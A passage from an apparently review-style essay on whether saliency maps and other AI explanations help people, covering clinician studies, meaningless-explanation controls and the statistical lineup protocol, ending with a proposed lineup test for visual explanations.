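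The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw the map. The second increase was not significant, and because the map always came last, it could have come from looking at the scan again. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%, close to the surgeons' accuracy with its help, so they may have followed it in most cases. When a map changed a surgeon's mind, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

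That model had no planted flaw, and few clinical studies test what happens when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer, for example by including misclassified cases. Two reported a benefit, two harm, one no effect and one mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, which is a disadvantage when the model is flawed.

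The two studies that reported harm were both published in 2025. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. The review gives this figure for the misclassified cases in one place and for predictions in general in another, so it is unclear how often the clinicians followed the AI when it was wrong. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. Diagnoses were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with a plain confidence score. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues tested a single bias that ran through a series of cases, which neither of these studies did, and it was several times larger than any study in the review.

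The two studies that reported a benefit showed people more than heat maps. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and in the other, ten saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the studies are small. Comparison also probably helps only people who know what differences to look for, since the people who judged dog breeds with the help of similar photographs accepted more wrong labels.

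Better heat maps may not be enough either. The review mentions a 2023 experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms with explanations the researchers had designed by hand. Heat maps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. Because people drew these maps, an unfaithful saliency method cannot explain this result. In a 2024 eye-tracking study, physicians spent no more time looking at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which suggests that attention is part of the problem.

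## Experiments that use meaningless explanations as a control

Most of the experiments so far compared people who saw an explanation with people who did not. If the first group does better, the information in the explanation may have helped, but so may the presence of another picture. People who see a heat map may study the photograph longer, try harder, or trust the model more because it comes with an explanation. Researchers can separate these effects by using a meaningless explanation, which looks like a real one but carries no information about the model.

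A 1978 experiment by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz shows why a control with meaningless explanations matters. As Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information.

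If an experiment has both control groups, the effect of an explanation splits into two parts:

real − none = (real − meaningless) + (meaningless − none)

Each term is a group's average score. The first bracket is the effect of the information, and the second is the effect of adding any map. In Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment, people scored 85.0% with SmoothGrad maps, 76.7% with meaningless maps and 75.2% with none. Of the 9.8-point gain, 8.3 points came from the information in the maps and 1.5 from having a map. In their husky and wolf experiment, meaningless maps lowered accuracy by three points, so comparing Grad-CAM only with no map slightly understated the effect of its information.

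A developer deciding whether to add explanations to a product needs to compare them with no explanation, so *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) is too harsh in calling that comparison flawed. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, more sensibly includes a group without explanations and, for studies that compare methods, a group that sees another kind of explanation, such as a random one. Im and colleagues' oracle map is the opposite control, since it shows how well people do when a map is as informative as possible.

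A meaningless picture is harder to make than a meaningless sentence. A sentence can repeat what the reader already knows, but a heat map always highlights something. If it highlights the wall behind a person, viewers may conclude that the model relied on the wall, which makes the map misleading rather than uninformative. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by using maps that highlighted the most conspicuous object, regardless of what the classifier had used. Such maps look plausible, but they can still direct people to the useful part of the photograph.

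People judging ImageNet labels did about as well with maps made without the classifier as with Grad-CAM maps. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time with the control maps, significantly more often than with Extremal Perturbation, a real saliency method. The lower accuracy with Extremal Perturbation therefore came from something about its maps, not from people being distracted by having a map.

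### Guessing ages with real and random maps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a convolutional network's prediction, and some saw a saliency map with it. The network was about as accurate as people, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of them.

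Everyone who saw a prediction saw one from this same strong network. Only the maps differed:

- The real maps came from the strong network, using Integrated Gradients. They mostly highlighted the areas around the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- The spurious maps came from a second network with a planted flaw. The researchers had multiplied the brightness of the background in its training photographs by a factor that rose steadily with age, from 0.25 at age 0 to 5 at age 100. Its maps often highlighted both the face and the background.
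- The random maps used neither a network nor the photograph. A program picked a point near the border of the image, scattered 50 points around it, placed a soft round spot on each and added the spots up. The result was a blotch away from the face, in the same colours as the real maps.

The researchers gave participants a short guide to reading the maps and asked them to consider the map before guessing. The table shows the average error and how much each map changed the distance between people's guesses and the network's prediction. A positive change means people followed the network less closely.

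| Shown with the photograph | Mean error in years (95% interval) | Change in distance from prediction, in years (95% interval) | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | Reference | – |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
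| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

The prediction clearly helped, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy or how closely people followed the network. Chu and colleagues conclude that explanation quality hardly mattered.

#### How large an effect could the study have missed?

Before collecting data, the researchers calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year. They collected about 828, which they calculated gave them a 93% chance of detecting it. On these figures, they could be fairly confident in ruling out differences of more than a year, but not differences of half a year.

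However, the calculation was optimistic. A 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference implies that errors would have a standard deviation of about six years, but the intervals in the table imply seven to nine, which lowers the chance to roughly 70%. Even 70% may be too high, because each person made about ten guesses and the calculation treats them all as independent.

The published intervals are also consistent with a useful effect. People with real maps were 0.7 years more accurate than people with random maps, with a margin of error of about 0.7 years. The true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to 1.4 years, and the upper end is nearly as large as the benefit of seeing the model's prediction.

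Results from other groups in the experiment suggest that the 0.7 years may be mostly chance. The researchers had told participants how accurate the network was, and expected faulty maps to do more harm without this information. But when they withheld it, the average error with random maps was 8.0 years, the same as with real maps. The error was also 8.0 years when they showed no map and instead introduced the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot beside each prediction.

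#### Did people notice?

The survey asked two things at once, how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so the ratings may not mean that people found random maps reasonable. A bright blotch on a wall is easy to understand even if it makes no sense as an explanation. Participants also saw only one kind of map, so those who rated the random maps had no real ones to compare them with.

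Some participants noticed that the maps were odd. One person shown random maps wrote that the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations" and gave its predictions little weight. Another thought the model did a poor job of recognizing faces but used its predictions anyway because the ages sounded mostly right. This was sensible, since the predictions came from a good network. The experiment therefore shows that odd maps did not reliably change how people used good predictions, but it does not show that people failed to notice the problem with the maps.

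Real maps may also have been of little use in this task. Knowing that a network used the skin around someone's eyes does not tell a person whether that skin is 40 or 50 years old. If so, people would make similar guesses with real and random maps even if they could easily tell the maps apart.

People can react more strongly when asked about the model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier and estimated its accuracy. They significantly underestimated it when the classifier's explanations made little sense to a human. Müller likewise found mixed results across studies. In two experiments, people did better with real maps than with randomly selected areas of the image, but in several others the quality of the maps had little effect.

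### A random chart that beat chance

A meaningless explanation can also show that a task is easier than it looks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to choose the better of two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. The models used facts such as the number of bedrooms rather than photographs, but the explanations, like saliency maps, scored how much each input mattered.

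One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. In each of ten trials, participants saw a listing with its real price, both models' predictions and errors, and a bar chart for each model showing the features that mattered most. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

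One group saw bars of random length. The other groups saw SHAP values or the weights of two simple models, ridge and lasso regression. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a "dense" one with 19 features and a "sparse" one with eight more. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Data | Random charts | SHAP charts | Lasso charts | Ridge charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
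| Sparse | 60.2 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Both | 54.8 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 |

People shown random charts were right 60.2% of the time on sparse data, more often than people shown ridge or lasso charts. Random charts contain no helpful information, so one would expect 50% accuracy. A habit of choosing the model on the left cannot explain this result, because the order of the two models was random.

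Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with no other basis for choosing picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, even though the instructions warned that this model would not always be the better one. Always choosing that model would give the right answer in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse ones, or 50% and 60%, almost exactly what people scored. The researchers say this explanation needs its own experiment, and the close match could be a coincidence.

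Chance variation between participants is a less likely cause. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people and gave around 1,000 answers, and guessing would almost never get 60% of 1,000 independent answers right. However, there were only ten different listings, so a single listing that led everyone to the right model for the wrong reason would raise the average by five points. Dinu and colleagues found that scores depended more on the listing than on almost anything else they measured.

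If they are right about the displayed errors, the real explanations on sparse data should be compared with the random charts rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. SHAP scored 69.5%, which is almost 20 points above guessing but only nine points above the random charts.

Even those nine points may not come from the explanation. The SHAP group compared a different pair of models than the ridge and lasso groups did. On sparse data, the SHAP models had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. People with SHAP charts therefore had a much larger difference to find, and the displayed errors may have made it more obvious. On dense data, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better. Comparing real explanations with meaningless ones isolates the effect of the explanation only if everything else stays the same, as the predictions did in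 the age experiment.

### Empty reasons in other settings

Researchers outside image classification often call meaningless explanations placebo or "placebic" explanations. Eiband and colleagues tested them by having 30 people use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

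On most questions about trust, the median answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and about the same for the two kinds. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The placebo also had some content. It told people that following the recommendation would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

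A larger study found no benefit from empty explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each case, one group was told why that age was best, for example because a person with a long lifespan gains from higher monthly payments. Another group was told only that the best age depended on the facts provided. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for people who had seen real explanations, 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none.

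The real explanations were significantly better than the empty ones on this measure, but not significantly better than no explanation. A meaningless control can therefore make an explanation look either more or less useful than a comparison with no explanation would. People were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were real or empty, so their satisfaction ratings did not reflect how much they had learned.

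Empty or false explanations do not always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues showed people an AI system's predictions and asked them whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the predictions when they came with plausible but bogus explanations than when they came with none.

Clinicians can also do worse with a bad explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues gave eight clinicians a model's recommended insulin doses with lists of the factors behind them. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the lists so that each factor was shown with the wrong effect. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

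This experiment tested misleading explanations rather than meaningless ones, because experts had checked that none of the shuffled items was medically plausible. The measure of benefit also combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who rightly became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation may have been counted as harmed.

Across these studies, a meaningless or faulty explanation sometimes raised trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no clear effect. Researchers therefore cannot subtract a standard placebo effect from their results. They have to measure the effect in each experiment, with the same task and display.

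### Groups that never compare the two

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) warns that a placebo control may not work if participants can easily identify the placebo. In a drug trial, patients who recognize the sugar pill no longer expect to get better, which spoils the comparison. With visual explanations, however, it is useful to know whether people can tell a real one from a meaningless one, because if they cannot, they are not getting any information about the model from the real one.

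Participants in these experiments never have to tell meaningful explanations from meaningless ones. Each group sees one kind of explanation, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores on another task, such as guessing ages. Similar averages could mean that people cannot tell the explanations apart, or that they can but the difference doesn't help with the task. Differences between people also make the comparison less precise, which is partly why the results of the age experiment were so uncertain even with 83 people per group.

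A direct test would show people real and meaningless explanations side by side and ask which is which, as the lineup does with one real plot among several decoys. The choice of decoys would matter a great deal, because anyone who expects a network to judge age from the face could pick out Chu and colleagues' random maps, which never highlighted it. Telling the strong network's maps from those of the network that had learned to use the background would be harder and much closer to detecting a flaw.

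## The lineup protocol in statistical graphics

Statisticians already use a test of this kind for plots of data. They need one because people readily see patterns in random noise, which Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) call apophenia. A scatterplot of random points usually contains something that looks like a cluster, a gap or a trend, and a viewer who sees only that plot cannot tell whether the pattern arose by chance.

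Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) introduced the lineup protocol in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* and illustrated the problem it addresses with measurements of 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia patients. A program searched for the two-dimensional view that best separated the patients by type of leukaemia, and the resulting plot showed distinct groups. But when the researchers shuffled the patients' labels at random and repeated the search, most of the plots still showed distinct groups. With so many genes and so few patients, the program can almost always find a view that separates the labelled groups. The groups in the real plot were further apart than in any of the shuffled ones, so some of the separation was probably real, but nobody could have judged how much from the real plot alone. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues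 (2024) mention a published study in which researchers read too much into such a plot, although the groups they compared did not differ.

Comparing real pictures with artificial ones is an older idea than the lineup protocol. In 1954, Scott, Shane and Swanson tested a theory of how galaxies cluster by making an artificial photographic plate of about 2,700 galaxies and comparing it with a real one. They had to plot the galaxies by hand, using published tables of random numbers. Buja and colleagues later turned such comparisons into a formal test, with rules about who may see which plot and when.

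### How a lineup works

The test takes its name from the police lineup, in which a witness tries to pick out a suspect from a row of innocent people. It starts with a null hypothesis, a statement that the pattern of interest is absent. In one example, Buja and colleagues use 1984 ratings of American cities, which include a climate score and housing costs. The null hypothesis is that housing costs are unrelated to climate.

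The analyst then creates data for which the null hypothesis is true. In this example, a program shuffles the housing costs among the cities. Each shuffled dataset has the same climate scores and costs as the real one, but shuffling removes any link between them. If the null hypothesis is that a statistical model is correct, the analyst simulates new data from the model instead. The analyst often has to estimate some of the model's properties from the real data first, which makes the test approximate, whereas shuffling gives an exact test.

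The program draws a null plot from each artificial dataset in the same style as the real plot. For a lineup of m plots, it makes m − 1 null plots, usually 19, and puts the real plot in a random position among them. The analyst removes titles, axis labels and anything else that reveals the subject, so that viewers judge only what they see.

Finally, someone who has never seen the real plot picks the one that differs most from the rest. Analysts can test themselves once if the program hides the real plot's position, but a second attempt would not count because they might recognize the plot. Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2015), in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, used the same data in more than one lineup and made sure that nobody saw two lineups with the same data.

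Viewers of a lineup don't need to know in advance what to look for. They can respond to any feature, because chance patterns of every kind can appear in the null plots too. A conventional test requires the analyst to name a feature before seeing the data, because noticing two clusters in a plot and then testing the same data for two clusters proves little. Lineup viewers can explain their choice afterwards, which helps the analyst work out what is unusual about the data. Not having to name a feature in advance would be useful for finding model flaws, which are often unanticipated.

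### The Rorschach protocol

Buja and colleagues also proposed a companion test, the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test. A viewer looks at a series of null plots and reports any patterns. Null plots contain no real patterns, so every report is a false alarm, and the share of plots that prompt one is the viewer's false-alarm rate for that kind of plot. The protocol only measures this rate, whereas a lineup limits it to a level chosen beforehand.

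Viewers who know that every plot is random may stop taking the task seriously. The person running the test should therefore keep them unsure, for example by having a program insert the real plot with a known probability. That person also shouldn't have seen the real plot, to avoid giving anything away.

Many of the experiments with planted flaws, including Colin and colleagues' with huskies and wolves, had no comparable check.

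### From picks to a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, the real plot is another random plot, so a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it from a lineup of 20. If a single viewer picks it, the p-value is therefore 0.05. Adding more null plots would lower the p-value, but people will look through only a limited number.

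Adding viewers is more practical. If K people view the lineup independently and k of them pick the real plot, the p-value is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, x) · (1/m)^x · (1 − 1/m)^(K − x), summed from x = k to K

C(K, x) is the number of ways to choose x people out of K. (Buja and colleagues' paper prints P(X ≤ k), which must be a slip.) Suppose three out of ten people pick the real plot from a lineup of 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that nobody picks it is 59.9%, the chance that exactly one person does is 31.5%, and the chance that exactly two do is 7.5%. The chance that three or more do is the remainder, so the p-value is about 0.012. If only two people had picked it, the p-value would be 0.086.

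#### Why viewers of the same lineup are not independent

This calculation assumes that the ten viewers choose independently, but they all look at the same 20 plots. One of those plots may by chance contain an odd-looking point that everyone notices. When the null hypothesis is true, that plot is the real one in 1 out of 20 lineups. If viewers always agreed on the oddest plot, all ten would pick the real plot 5% of the time and nobody would pick it otherwise. The p-value for three or more picks would then be 0.05 instead of 0.012 or less.

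Actual viewers agree to some extent. Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, account for this with a Dirichlet distribution, which allows some null plots to be more eye-catching than others. In its simplest form, a single number α describes how evenly the plots attract attention, and the p-value becomes

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, x) · B(x + α, K − x + (m − 1)α) / B(α, (m − 1)α), summed from x = k to K

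where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. If α is very large, all plots are equally eye-catching and the result is the same as before. With α = 1, the most eye-catching plot attracts about 18% of the picks on average, and the p-value for three picks out of ten rises from 0.012 to 0.033. With α = 0.1, a few plots attract most of the picks and the p-value is 0.073. It can exceed 0.05 because two or three plots in the same lineup may each attract three or more viewers, which gives the real plot more than one chance in 20 of being among them.

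Researchers can estimate α by showing people lineups that contain only null plots and measuring how strongly their picks cluster. Li and colleagues collected 720 judgments of 36 such lineups.

The correction also matters with many viewers. One of Loy and colleagues' lineups showed a line for each of 65 London schools, relating pupils' exam results to their earlier reading scores. The null plots came from a model in which all schools had the same slope. Of 73 viewers, 11 picked the real plot. The plain binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.001, but an earlier correction for dependence gave 0.017. The researchers then let the slopes vary in the model and made new null plots from it. None of 64 new viewers picked the real plot, so the improved model seemed to fit. If viewers guessed independently, the chance that none of them would pick the real plot is less than 4%. This result is less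 surprising if some of the null plots caught most people's attention.

Loy and colleagues recommend making several lineups of the same data with different null plots, and used five themselves. This reduces the dependence between viewers' judgments but does not remove it, because everyone still judges the same real plot.

### Lineups compared with conventional tests

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. For a lineup, power depends on how likely each viewer is to pick the real plot and on how many viewers there are. Suppose each viewer has a 30% chance of picking it. If we treat their picks as independent, ten viewers would produce a significant result (at least three correct picks) 62% of the time. With 20 viewers, significance requires at least four correct picks, and the power is 89%.

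Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared lineups with conventional tests in 2013, using simulated data so that they knew the right answers. Online workers picked, for example, the scatterplot with the steepest slope or the pair of box plots with the largest difference between two groups. According to Li and colleagues, the lineups had about the same power as a t-test, the standard test for such effects. When Majumder and colleagues contaminated the data in a way that violated the t-test's assumptions, the lineups did much better. These results support the method, but the questions told viewers which feature to judge, which is easier than looking for a difference of any kind.

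Li and colleagues tested this more open task with residual plots. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value a model predicts. If the model is right, the residuals should scatter evenly around zero. The researchers simulated data with one of two problems: a curved relationship that the model treated as straight, or random scatter that was wider in some parts of the plot than in others. They recruited 443 people online, who judged 1,152 lineups and gave 7,974 answers. Each person saw 20 lineups and could select any number of plots as different, including none.

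The main comparison covers 279 lineups in which the data were spread evenly along the horizontal axis. Eleven people judged each lineup. The table shows how often each method rejected the model at the 5% level. The conventional test was one designed for the specific problem.

| Problem with the model | Conventional test | Lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Curved relationship | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven scatter | 76% | 56% |

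The lineups rejected the model in only one case where the conventional test did not, and the conventional test nearly rejected it there (p = 0.056, compared with 0.026 for the lineup).

Li and colleagues argue that the conventional tests are too sensitive because many of the extra rejections concern defects too small to matter, which viewers are right to ignore. They may be right, but they did not measure how much harm the small defects would do, and they say that someone still has to work out how large a defect is too large.

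Part of the gap also arises because the real plot has to be more extreme than every null plot in its lineup. If it is just unusual enough for a conventional test to reject the model at the 5% level, it is more extreme than 95% of all possible null plots. The chance that it is more extreme than all 19 null plots in a lineup is then only 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. In the other 62% of lineups, even a perfect viewer would pick a null plot. More viewers per lineup would probably also have led to more rejections. Viewers' failure to find the real plot is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the model.

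The study supports the claim that lineups can detect problems nobody has specified. The conventional test for curves has a setting that determines how complex a curve it can detect, and at the recommended value it lost much of its power on a curve with many bends. The lineup has no such setting, though people also found this curve the hardest to see. The conventional tests' power also depended much more than the lineups' on how the data were spread along the horizontal axis.

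### Viewers, questions and plot designs

A lineup is of little use as a test if its result depends heavily on who looks at it. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) combined ten online experiments with 2,321 participants and 1,911 lineups. Gender made no significant difference to how often people found the real plot. Age, country and education made significant differences, but only of a few percentage points. For example, a person with a graduate degree would find the real plot in 37.7% of lineups of average difficulty, compared with 33.6% for an otherwise similar person with no education beyond high school. This comparison is imprecise because many Indian participants seem to have understood "graduate degree" as any university degree.

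The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more. Under the researchers' model, the person without a degree would find the real plot in 83% of lineups one standard deviation easier than average, but in only 5% of those one standard deviation harder. Individual skill also varied considerably in ways these demographic traits do not explain. Loy and colleagues cite evidence that training in mathematical reasoning helps.

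Practice made people faster but not clearly more accurate. Majumder and colleagues were disappointed, because they had hoped that lineups would help students learn to read plots. But the result is convenient for researchers who recruit viewers online, since people seem to need little training.

The position of the real plot had no significant effect either, but the evidence is limited. The experiment tested five positions with 111 people and collected only four or five answers per lineup. One set of null plots made the real plot harder to find wherever it was placed, which is another reason to use several sets.

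Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, tried to predict such difficulty before recruiting anyone. A simple version of their method divides each scatterplot into a grid, counts the points in each cell and measures how much the counts differ between two plots. One can then compute

δ = (average distance of the real plot from the null plots) − (largest average distance of any null plot from the other null plots)

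A positive δ means the real plot stands out more than any null plot, so the lineup should be easy. The best measure of distance depends on the type of plot and the question. For box plots, for instance, a measure based on the edges and middle lines of the boxes reflects what people compare more closely than a count of points does.

The wording of the question also affects what people pick. One lineup in Majumder and colleagues' paper compared the result of the 2012 US presidential election with simulated results based on the polls. Each plot showed a red and a blue tower for the two candidates. When asked which plot was the most different, some viewers may have picked the only one in which the red tower was taller, even if another had a larger gap between the towers. Asking for the largest gap would prevent this but would also tell people what to look for.

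Because a lineup measures how easily people see a pattern, researchers can also use it to compare ways of drawing the same data. They show the same lineup to two groups of viewers, drawn in a different style for each group. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) used this method to compare versions of a plot that shows whether data follow a normal distribution. Small visual differences can affect how often people see a pattern. Li and colleagues found that people noticed uneven scatter slightly more often when the points formed a triangle narrowing to the left than when they formed its mirror image, although the two patterns are statistically equivalent.

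### What it means to pick out the real plot

If viewers pick the real plot, the null hypothesis is probably false. How informative this is depends on the null hypothesis. Buja and colleagues made one lineup from the tips left by 244 dining parties, with null plots generated by assuming that tips follow a normal distribution. Few people would expect tips to follow one, since tips are never negative and people like round sums. The real histogram is easy to spot in such a lineup, but picking it out means little until the viewer explains what looked different.

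Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, make this objection more generally. Null hypotheses can be naive or obviously false, and having to choose one gives the analyst another way to influence the result. They therefore consider it "problematic" to treat a lineup as equivalent to an exact statistical test. They also point out that a person looking at a scatterplot judges many things at once, such as clumps, skew and trends, and may not be aware of all these judgements.

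They would rather treat a lineup as a model check, in which the viewer compares the real data with data simulated from a model and asks how they differ, not just whether they do. Suppose a histogram shows how long an app's users sleep, and the null plots assume a normal distribution. Seeing that fewer people than expected sleep very long hours is more useful than rejecting the normal distribution, which is at best an approximation.

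The basic calculation holds despite this objection. If the null plots follow the null hypothesis and the viewer has not seen the data, the chance of picking the real plot by accident is 1 in 20, however many features the viewer considers. The meaning and likelihood of a rejection are less certain because both depend on the analyst's choice of null plots.

A poor choice of null plots can give the real plot away. If the real measurements are rounded to whole numbers and the simulated ones have many decimal places, the points in the real plot will line up in stripes, and viewers will pick it whether or not it contains the pattern the analyst cares about. Statisticians call a correct rejection for the wrong reason a type III error, and asking viewers for their reasons can expose it. Hullman and Gelman note that it can be difficult to generate null plots that match the real plot in every respect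 except the one of interest.

Null plots can also contain distractions. In another of Buja and colleagues' examples, curves showed how wages grew with experience for three racial groups, and the null plots used shuffled group labels. The interesting difference was that one curve in the real plot flattened out after about six years. But there were few data for the longest careers, so the curves drifted apart at the right-hand edge of nearly every plot, in some null plots more than in the real one. Buja and colleagues asked viewers to concentrate on the areas with more data. Even then, one null plot might have looked the most different because its three curves were almost identical. Viewers can also misunderstand the task. In a lineup meant to reveal departures from a straight line, some of Loy and colleagues' participants chose a plot because its points were the straightest.

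### A computer as the viewer

Recruiting people for every plot is slow and costly, so Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained a convolutional network to read residual plots. It was based on VGG16, the network that people tried to predict in the experiment with cats and horses. The training set contained 80,000 simulated plots. For each one, the network learned to estimate how far the residuals were from those of a correct model:

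D = log(1 + D_KL)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. D is 0 for a correct model and usually less than 7 for a wrong one. On new plots, the best version of the network was off by about 0.43 on average, even though its input was an image of only 32 by 32 pixels.

The network takes one plot at a time as input, because giving it whole lineups worked less well in a pilot study. To simulate a lineup, the researchers had the network score all 20 plots and rejected the model if the real plot had the highest score. The network made its largest errors on plots from correct models, for which it overestimated D. Since it scores the null plots too, much of this bias should cancel out in the comparison.

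The researchers then applied the network to the lineups that people had judged in their earlier study. Its decisions matched those of the conventional tests for 86% of the lineups with uneven scatter and 80% of those with curves, but matched the human decisions for only 68% and 67%. It was less sensitive than the conventional tests and more sensitive than people. The network can therefore save effort in checking a statistical model, but its results are a poor guide to what people see, so testing whether people can see a difference still requires human viewers.

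One of the paper's demonstrations uses a dataset whose residual plot looks like a dinosaur. Conventional tests for curves and uneven scatter found nothing wrong, but a normality test did, and the network rejected the model. To find out why, the researchers computed a plain gradient map, which showed the dinosaur's outline. They took this as strong evidence that the network relies on patterns that people can see. But even an untrained filter can trace an outline, so the map would be more convincing if it were compared with maps from networks that had not learned to read residual plots.

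### Lineups and displays of uncertainty

A lineup shows the effect of chance by placing several plots side by side, but a single plot can also show it. On a map of average incomes, for example, the colour of each region usually represents a single estimate, even if the estimate comes from a small survey and could easily be wrong. A display of uncertainty is meant to show how uncertain each estimate is, so that viewers don't see a pattern that the data cannot support.

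*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compares a lineup to a hypothesis test, because a lineup shows what could have happened if the null hypothesis were true. It compares a display of uncertainty to a confidence interval, because the display shows the range of values compatible with the data.

They value lineups because viewers can respond to a pattern without interpreting it. Asking people to extract a number or make a decision also tests their knowledge of statistics and their prior beliefs. But they argue that a lineup cannot show whether a display of uncertainty works. Such a display should hide patterns due to chance, and a lineup does not reveal whether viewers see a pattern in any one plot. In the leukaemia example, people could see clear groups in most of the null plots. Failing to pick out the real plot would not have meant that they saw no groups in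 it.

Mason and colleagues therefore adapted the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which people try to read a number made of coloured dots. They hid such patterns in five kinds of map and varied how strongly the pattern stood out from the noise. A good map should show the pattern when a conventional test would find it significant and hide it otherwise. Maps that use one aspect of colour for the estimate and another for its uncertainty, a common design, did not prevent people from seeing patterns due to chance, but maps based on random samples did. One of these divides each region into small pixels and colours each with a different value that the data allow, so an uncertain region looks speckled.

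Saliency maps usually resemble the ordinary income map in this respect. SmoothGrad, for example, displays only the average of many maps, so viewers cannot see how much those maps differed.

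## How to build a lineup test for visual explanations

No published study appears to have run a full lineup on saliency maps or feature visualizations. The closest is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the objects in photographs. Each screen showed a three-by-three grid of pictures, and the researchers noted its resemblance to a lineup. But all nine pictures showed the same map with different display settings, so there were no null pictures and no correct one to pick. The design below is therefore a proposal that combines parts researchers have already used separately.

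### Choosing the null pictures

A lineup of explanations would hide one real picture among, say, 19 null pictures. Researchers can make the null pictures in at least four ways, and what a correct pick means depends on which way they choose.

| Null pictures | What a correct pick suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maps from networks with random weights | The picture depends on training | Whether it differs between two trained networks |
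| Maps from networks trained on shuffled labels | The picture depends on the link between images and labels | Whether the network uses the right evidence |
| Maps computed for other images | The picture depends on this image | Whether it depends on the network at all |
| Maps from clean networks with other random seeds | The flaw changes the picture | Whether viewers understand the change |

The first two rows are the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, with people judging the maps instead of a similarity score. A map of pure noise can do well on the similarity score, but it would fail a lineup because it would look like the 19 null maps and viewers could not pick it out. A lineup compares how much the real map differs from the null maps with how much the null maps differ from one another.

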